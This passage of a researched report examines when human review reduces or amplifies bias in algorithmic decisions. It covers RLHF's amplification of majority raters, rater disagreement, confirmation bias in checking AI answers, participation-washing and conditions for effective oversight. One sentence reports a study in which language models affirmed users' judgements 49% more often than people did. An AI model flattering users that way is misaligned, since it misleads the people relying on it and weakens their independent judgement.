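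In the first study, about a quarter of participants gave feedback that widened the gap between men and women in their personal models. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not predict such effects, though 58 people are too few to rule out a link. Many also objected to things that the usual fairness measures ignore. They most often reweighted the applicant's car ownership, and on average they wanted it to count for 63% less.

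Taka and colleagues conclude that lay feedback can improve fairness, but their results show more clearly that it can change a model in ways the participants did not intend. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones, and the shared model learned from their conflicting answers. The researchers measured accuracy against past clients' recorded payment difficulties. Like the screener who picks out a Westside family missing from the county's files, a participant who corrected for a record they thought unfair could only lower the model's measured accuracy.

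### How a language model learns from comparisons

Developers of language models pool human judgements on a much larger scale, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
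2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, to predict those choices.
3. They tune the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version.

If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This formula treats each answer as having a single hidden strength, and each rater's choice as a noisy sign of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls it a useful approximation that often works well. But the formula cannot represent two groups of raters who want different things, so it treats a rater who disagrees with the majority the same as one who clicked the wrong button.

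Suppose someone asks what to do about a father who can no longer live alone. Answer A recommends a care home, and answer B recommends that he move in with his children. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. It would be natural to expect the finished model to recommend a care home about 70% of the time, but Slocum and colleagues prove that it will go much further. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the fully tuned model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

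starting probability × p^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty in the third step. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the odds of A become (70/30)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The model then recommends a care home 99.98% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other splits.

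| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

These figures assume only two possible answers and tuning that reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. Still, the effect is strong enough to leave a wide margin for error. A model that initially favoured B ten to one would still end up giving A 99.8% of the time.

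The person who asked about their father sees confident advice and no sign that 30 raters would have answered differently. If those 30 came mostly from communities where families look after elderly parents at home, training has given their answer a low score because they were outnumbered. This is another case of reification, because it treats the number of people who prefer an answer as a measure of the answer's quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this kind of reward learning to a "hidden social welfare function", meaning a rule for weighing people's interests. The survey adds that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it also has no theory of whose preferences count.

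Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that one setting controls how varied the answers are and another controls how close the model stays to its earlier version. With the first setting at 1 and equal starting odds, the model would give A 70% of the time. But they found that quality dropped at such high settings and that a middle value worked best. They also point out that exaggerating the majority view is useful when the minority is mistaken. For example, if 30% of raters misread a drug label, the model should not give the wrong dose 30% of the time.

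Proportional answers would not necessarily serve the minority well either, since each user would get one view or the other at random. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, because someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style otherwise gets a model that fits them badly on all three. Personalization could work for style or for advice about a parent, but it helps less with a rule about what counts as hate speech, because the people the speech targets may not be the ones using the model.

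### How much raters' backgrounds matter

Evidence from real raters supports the concern that their backgrounds affect their ratings, but backgrounds explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for datasets of safety ratings that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Their search of major conferences produced 1,062 candidates, but only eight datasets qualified in all. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on an international survey of values and found that a rater's zone helped predict their ratings in six of the eight datasets.

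Saakyan and colleagues estimate that around 10% of all the items would pass as safe if developers ignored culture, even though raters from some cultural zone would consider them unsafe. But cultural zone explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and age, gender and ethnicity explained about another 5% when tested separately. Most of the differences were between individuals, so a developer could balance a panel perfectly by country and ethnicity and still miss most of the disagreement. Language models did not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, but they could help identify items those raters were likely to disagree on.

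Other studies found no demographic pattern, or a different source of disagreement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two ways of acting in everyday scenarios, and their tendencies were similar across all recorded demographic groups. The researchers still recommend including a wider range of cultures in future work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), qualified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's answers were therapeutically appropriate. They disagreed because they used different clinical frameworks, so recruiting better-qualified raters would not have produced a single right answer.

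In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, then trained models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so the average scores probably differed by less. Raters of the same gender, ethnicity or politics also disagreed considerably with one another.

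Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from white or liberal participants scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from Black or conservative participants. The differences were three to five percentage points. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of white or liberal participants, it will give higher scores to models trained on their ratings, so the results don't show that some groups give better feedback. Ali and colleagues found 85% agreement between its scores and human experts' judgments, but the experts' standards may also be closer to those of some groups than others.

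The same study compared ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each one reduced toxicity relative to a model without such training.

| What the model learned from | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

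Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, which Ali and colleagues present as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well, even though it also reduces the ratings for each answer to one number, so most of the benefit does not seem to come from keeping minority views separate. Requiring full agreement may have done badly mainly because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data to train on. The experiment measured overall toxicity and did not test whether people in the minority were happier with the result.

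Some disagreement between raters may not reflect their preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion about, then answered differently when asked again. Raters may do the same when asked to score a routine greeting for harm. They may also understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the same rater may also judge differently under different working conditions.

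In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any set of raters would flip some close votes, but they report that the inconsistency also pushed ratings in a particular direction. Such inconsistency complicates any plan to represent raters in proportion. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who compared the answers about the ageing father had no real view and split evenly. The other 60 would then have divided 50 to 10, so the true minority would be 17%, not 30%.

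If people working in a second language find the instructions harder and answer less consistently, a filter that removes inconsistent raters will remove a larger share of them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters the same question twice and varying its wording, which would help show whether inconsistent answers come from the rater or the question. A developer who did this would still need to check which groups the filter removed.

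### Judging answers that are usually right

Even a representative panel can reward good answers only if its members can recognise them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that an AI model had answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

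In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed each one with a chatbot, and then answered again. Their final answers were 71% accurate, better than their first answers but worse than the AI alone. Each participant had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. That figure overstates how well they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of those conversations the chatbot argued for the right answer. The overall accuracy implies that participants also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the AI had got right. The AI had got three times as many questions right as wrong, so review added more errors than it removed.

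Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants saw the AI's answer before they began, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Both groups finished about as accurate as the AI, at 73% and 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

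Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Alternatively, the AI may have been wrong on questions where the easiest material to find online is misleading. Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so their research was of some use. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was too small to prove much, but its results give no reason to think that seeing the AI's answer helped.

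If raters approve a convincing mistake, the reward model learns to reward it. Neither experiment compared questions about different groups of people, but raters would probably find it hardest to catch mistakes about communities they know little about. A panel with few members from those communities would have few people to correct these mistakes.

### Putting society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that human-in-the-loop control suits systems whose goals nobody disputes, such as an autopilot landing a plane safely. Other systems affect many people with competing interests. A manufacturer of driverless cars, for example, might favour passengers over pedestrians because passengers pay for the car. For these systems, society must also agree on trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and on who benefits and who loses. Rahwan sums this up as human-in-the-loop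 plus a social contract.

This was missing from the loan study, whose participants could correct individual decisions but had no way to choose between their three ideas of fairness. Rahwan is less clear about how a society would make such a choice. He suggests crowdsourcing as one tool, and he and his colleagues had collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas involving driverless cars. A survey of that size can show what most respondents want, but it pools preferences much as a reward model does, and it does not protect pedestrians if most respondents drive. Rahwan's comparison with government is more promising, because voters can remove the people in charge as well as tell them what they prefer.

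Where Rahwan writes about society as a whole, Roewer-Despres and Berscheid (2020), in *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration*, begin with the people a system is used on, who are often from marginalised groups. They call them "subjects" deliberately, because developers often release systems without proper testing and so experiment on them. Subjects would take part from the first discussion of what the system is for until the day it is retired, including every update. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid propose three tests for any such arrangement:

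- Coverage: does it include everyone the system affects, or can developers choose whom to consult?
- Integration: do subjects take part before and during development, or only complain afterwards?
- Outlook: can they propose systems they would like to have, as well as object to bad ones?

They applied these tests to their own earlier plan for holding AI developers accountable, and it did poorly. The plan let people challenge decisions after a system was in use, but gave them no part in building the system and no chance to ask whether AI was needed. Many legal rights to human review have the same limits. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients did ask whether AI was needed before the live pilot began, but the city went ahead.

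### Work, consultation or power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that inviting people to take part can make matters worse. They point out that machine learning already depends on mass participation, most of it unpaid or unacknowledged. People label images when they prove to a website that they are human, and improve traffic predictions by carrying a phone. Low-paid workers labelled the millions of photographs in ImageNet, a dataset used to develop many image-recognition systems. More participation of this kind would improve companies' products without giving the participants any say in them.

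A company can consult affected people about an AI system without giving them any power to change it, then cite the workshop they attended as evidence of consent. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". Some cities likewise require developers to hold public workshops before they can get a building permit, and the experts running them may ignore what they hear. Green objects to nominal reviewers for a similar reason, but a consulted community may lose more because its apparent agreement covers the whole system, not just one decision.

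Sloane and colleagues recommend three changes:

- Companies should treat participation as work. They should ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and pay people who contribute.
- They should design each consultation for its setting, make sure marginalised people have a real part in it, and record how it went so that others can learn from it.
- If they claim to pursue justice, they should form long-term partnerships and share what they know, which is difficult when the system is a trade secret.

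Partnership with affected people conflicts with the way technology companies make money. A company profits by selling the same model in many places at little extra cost, but it has to build a new partnership in each one. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can make a truly just product under those conditions, but they argue that it should at least budget for participation as its product spreads.

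Paying raters properly is worth doing for its own sake, but the loan study shows that the first recommendation alone does not give them any control over the model. Participants gave informed consent, and those in the first study received £5 for a half-hour session. But the researchers chose the fairness measures themselves and recruited members of the public rather than people a lender had refused. No lender had promised to act on the results.

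Sloane and colleagues find a more promising example in Indigenous data sovereignty, under which Indigenous peoples decide who can access data about them and how it is used. A community with that authority can withhold the data if a developer ignores its objections. A rater who objects to a question can usually only leave the job, and the developer can hire someone else to answer it.

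## When human review reduces bias: the cases compared

Child-welfare screeners made fewer racially unequal decisions than their risk score alone would have produced, while people in an American hiring experiment closely reproduced an AI's bias. Researchers have proposed several explanations for when review works, such as extra information or group discussion, but each fits only some of the cases. Some of the apparent conflict also arises because researchers compared the reviewers with different things.

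### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: they can change the system or its effects in a way that matters
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk
- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which is hard if they are exhausted or the work is too dull to hold their attention
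- fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare files had causal power, because they could hold back or release a payment, but they lacked epistemic access, because nobody told them why the model had selected a file.

Employers can also give a reviewer conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but says designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), a chapter by Melanie Fink groups the EU AI Act's oversight requirements under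 the reviewer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. None of these categories directly concerns the reviewer's intentions.

The Greek teachers are a difficult case for the four conditions. They could change the mark, had the correct answers on the screen, and had no obvious reason to want an unfair result, yet they removed only about half of the error. Sterz and colleagues count anchoring as a loss of epistemic access, so they could reply that the mark on the screen anchored the teachers' judgement. But if every failure counts as proof that the reviewer did not know enough, the conditions cannot predict who will fail. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, since that varies between jobs. Their list is therefore more useful for identifying what a particular reviewer lacks than for showing in advance that review will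 work.

They also define success as reducing risk rather than disparity. If a doctor catches some of an AI's errors on dark skin and many more of its errors on light skin, both groups of patients face less risk, but the gap between them may widen.

### The people around the reviewer

In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that relationships between people explain the quality of oversight better than one reviewer's relationship with a machine does. Banks accepts that system design matters, but emphasises how professionals deal with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect.

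The argument starts from the idea that professionals develop expertise by working with others. A doctor who is unsure about a scan might ask a colleague and learn from the disagreement. If an AI gives her a confident answer, she may not ask. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. This worry applies more to chatbots than to risk scores, which cannot flatter their readers.

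Relationships with developers matter for the more practical reason that reviewers may need developers to change the tool. Allegheny's screeners, for example, depended on the county and its developers to change which records the tool used. Banks does not measure whether better relationships reduce bias, and some of the cases suggest that more contact between reviewers is not enough to reduce it.

### What the pooled experiments measured

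Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

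The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
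| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most decisions in courts and welfare offices do, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). The estimate for creative tasks was positive but not statistically different from zero.

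The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, based on the 171 results that also tested the AI alone). People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the experiments were not designed to test that. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also limited the analysis to generative AI and excluded simple predictive models, so it would leave out a score like Colorado's.

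Both analyses measured performance, such as accuracy or speed, not equality between groups. A reviewer can make an AI's results less accurate but more equal, or the reverse.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when a person and an AI will be more accurate together than either is alone. Each must correct more of the other's errors than it adds. For the person, this is the earlier condition that ec be greater than (1 − e)w. Both conditions are easier to meet if the person and the AI make mistakes about different cases.

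This affects equality, as an invented example can show. Suppose that in both Eastside and Westside, an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and a reviewer working alone is wrong in 30%. The reviewer keeps her own answer 60% of the time when only the AI is wrong, and accepts the AI's answer 75% of the time when only she is wrong. When they agree, she changes nothing.

| Per 100 cases | Westside | Eastside |
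|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 18 |
| Only the AI wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Errors after review | 19 | about 22 |

The AI is equally accurate in both neighbourhoods, and so is the reviewer. Review still creates a gap of almost three points, because she shares more of the AI's mistakes about Eastside and so corrects fewer of them. Testing the AI and the reviewer separately would not reveal the gap.

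Campagner and colleagues also looked at seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often, so the combination loses its advantage. They found that combining the two can still help despite some automation bias if the person and the AI make different errors.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the main cases in which researchers measured a disparity, and some in which they did not measure one but human review failed in an informative way.

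| Case | What reviewers knew that the model did not | Could they see its errors? | Time and authority | Default? | Compared with | Effect on disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny screeners | The new allegation | Sometimes, by opening the original records | Time to read records; supervisors could override | Yes, for the highest scores | Score alone; screeners before the tool | Much smaller than with the score alone; up to 3.3 points smaller than before |
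| Colorado teams | The new allegation | Could look up most inputs, but got no explanation | Discussed each case; free to ignore the score | No | Teams without the score; estimates for the score alone | Probably smaller for some groups, but uncertain |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Details of the charges, officers' notes | Only by assessing the file themselves | Short hearings; could override for any reason | No, only a recommendation | Algorithm at the same release rate | Smaller for about a third of judges |
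| Jobindex recruiters | Other candidates, found by searching | Could read CVs, but not see gender | No fixed limit; could skip the list | No | List alone; recruiters who skipped it | Smaller than with the list alone; unclear against no list |
| American hiring experiment | Nothing beyond the CVs | Only as a pattern over several rounds | Four minutes; had to choose from five people | No | People without AI | Larger with biased advice |
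| Greek teachers | The correct answers | Yes | Could change the mark | No | The fair mark | Not measured; about half the error remained |
| Doctors diagnosing skin disease | Only what their own training told them | No | Answered first, then could revise | No | The same doctors alone | Larger among primary-care doctors |
| Dutch childcare officials | Documents from parents | No | Could stop payments; rules punished small mistakes | No | Nothing | Not measured |
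| Amsterdam's welfare pilot | What investigators found afterwards | City staff compared errors by group | A city official could end the project | No | Caseworkers | Bias changed direction |
| Detroit police | Could have checked the suspect's whereabouts | Not from the photo | Several people could have stopped the case | No | Nothing | Not measured |
| Lay people correcting a loan model | Their own views of fairness | Saw the effects of their own corrections in the second study | Could relabel decisions and reweight facts | No | Model before feedback | Slightly smaller in the first study, mostly larger in the second |

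### How much the baseline explains

In three of these cases, the same set of decisions can be compared with both the AI alone and people alone.

| | Compared with AI alone | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, corrected data | Racial gap 10.8 points smaller | Racial gap 0.7 points smaller |
| Jobindex | Ratio of women to men 0.155 closer to parity | Ratio 0.041 closer to parity |
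| Hiring experiment, severe bias for white candidates in well-paid jobs | Favoured white candidates 10 points less often | Favoured white candidates 41 points more often |

Compared with the AI alone, reviewers look helpful in all three rows. Someone who ignored the last column could report that people reduced bias in the hiring experiment, although the AI caused them to discriminate.

Stapleton and colleagues found that Allegheny's workers greatly reduced the tool's racial gap, but the gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The choice of baseline fully explains this difference, because the first comparison is with the tool alone and the second is with decisions made before the tool. The baseline matters for performance too. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

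Jobindex and the hiring experiment still differ when both are compared with people working alone, partly because only Jobindex's recruiters had a gap to narrow. The choice of baseline also doesn't explain why Allegheny's screeners narrowed the score's gap while most of the bail judges did not, because both were compared with the algorithm alone. But the measures differ, since the Allegheny studies compared overall investigation rates, while the bail study compared defendants with the same estimated potential for misconduct.

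The Dutch childcare scandal and the arrest in Detroit have no baseline without human review. They show that reviewers can let serious errors through, but not that there would have been fewer errors without reviewers.

### Which conditions hold up

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate what makes human review reduce bias. A counterexample can still show that a condition is not enough for review to reduce bias, or that review can do so without it.

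The best-supported explanation for why human review reduces bias is that reviewers have independent information. Allegheny's screeners could correct scores that were too low partly because they had the original records and a new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers might deliberately leave some information out of a model so that staff keep an advantage over it. But extra information helps only if reviewers know which parts of it matter. The bail judges also had information the algorithm lacked, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm.

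At Jobindex, recruiters who checked the AI's list found most of their candidates by searching afterwards. Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job. Yet the freelancers who researched an AI's answers online were no more accurate than the AI. A recruiter can add a good candidate without deciding that the AI was wrong about anyone, whereas the freelancers had to reject the AI's answer to improve on it.

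Larger teams in Colorado seemed to narrow some gaps more, so group discussion might explain some of the success there. But the teams that could not see the score also discussed each case, and they still had a large racial gap. Detroit's extra reviewers did not prevent another wrongful arrest either. To reduce bias, a group needs members who know different things or are willing to disagree.

Some Allegheny caseworkers knew that racial bias affected who was reported and made allowances for it, which supports warning reviewers about a model's bias. However, Jobindex's recruiters could not see anyone's gender and still chose a more equal mix of men and women than the AI did. Reviewers therefore do not always need to be aware of a bias to reduce it. A general warning like Wisconsin's also does not identify which scores to change.

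Measuring outcomes by group helped Amsterdam discover that its model had a new bias in live use. It was less helpful to the people who corrected the loan model, because they could see the effects of their own corrections but not the combined effect of everyone's. Someone has to measure the results of the whole process and have the power to act on them.

Limiting discretion has a mixed record too. Allegheny's racial gap fell most among families whose high scores made investigation the default. But Kentucky's judges departed from their lenient default more often when the defendant was Black. The results may differ because Allegheny's supervisors had to approve each exception. Sterz and colleagues warn that such a requirement can also stop reviewers from correcting real errors, since they may avoid overrides they would have to justify.

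The conditions that let human review reduce bias when a tool is new may not last. Over time, reviewers might learn where the model fails, or they might stop looking for its errors. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

### Faults a reviewer can and cannot reach

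Even a reviewer who met every condition could correct only some of the faults that make a system unequal.

| Fault | Example | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output in one case | Allegheny's tool left out part of a family's history | The screener, by opening the records |
| The label | Removal from home stood for danger to a child | The county and its developers |
| The categories | Dutch citizenship stood for legal residence | The tax authority |
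| Who enters the data | Allegheny's records include public therapy but not private therapy | The county, which chooses the records |
| The purpose | Amsterdam looked for suspicious claims, not for people missing out on benefits | The city's leaders |

Hashky and Ragan classify people's roles in reducing bias as operational, technical or governance. Someone who reviews individual cases has an operational role, but most of the faults in the table come from technical or policy decisions made before any case reaches the reviewer. Those decisions can spread widely. Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 ACLU survey that found 26 American states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

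The boundary is not completely fixed. A screener who thinks the label exaggerates the danger in families who use public services can discount their scores one at a time. But she can't reliably tell how much to discount them, and she can't help a family whose file never reaches her.

A screener's overrides could help the county correct the model. If screeners repeatedly override scores for the same kind of family, the county has reason to check whether the label or the data are at fault. It would need to collect the reasons for overrides and compare them across cases, which no individual screener can do.

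The boundary also affects who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for a risk only if they have enough power over it, know enough about it and control their own actions. By that standard, the Detroit detective was responsible for not checking where Robert Williams had been on the day of the theft, and the department's leaders were responsible for letting detectives use facial recognition without a policy.
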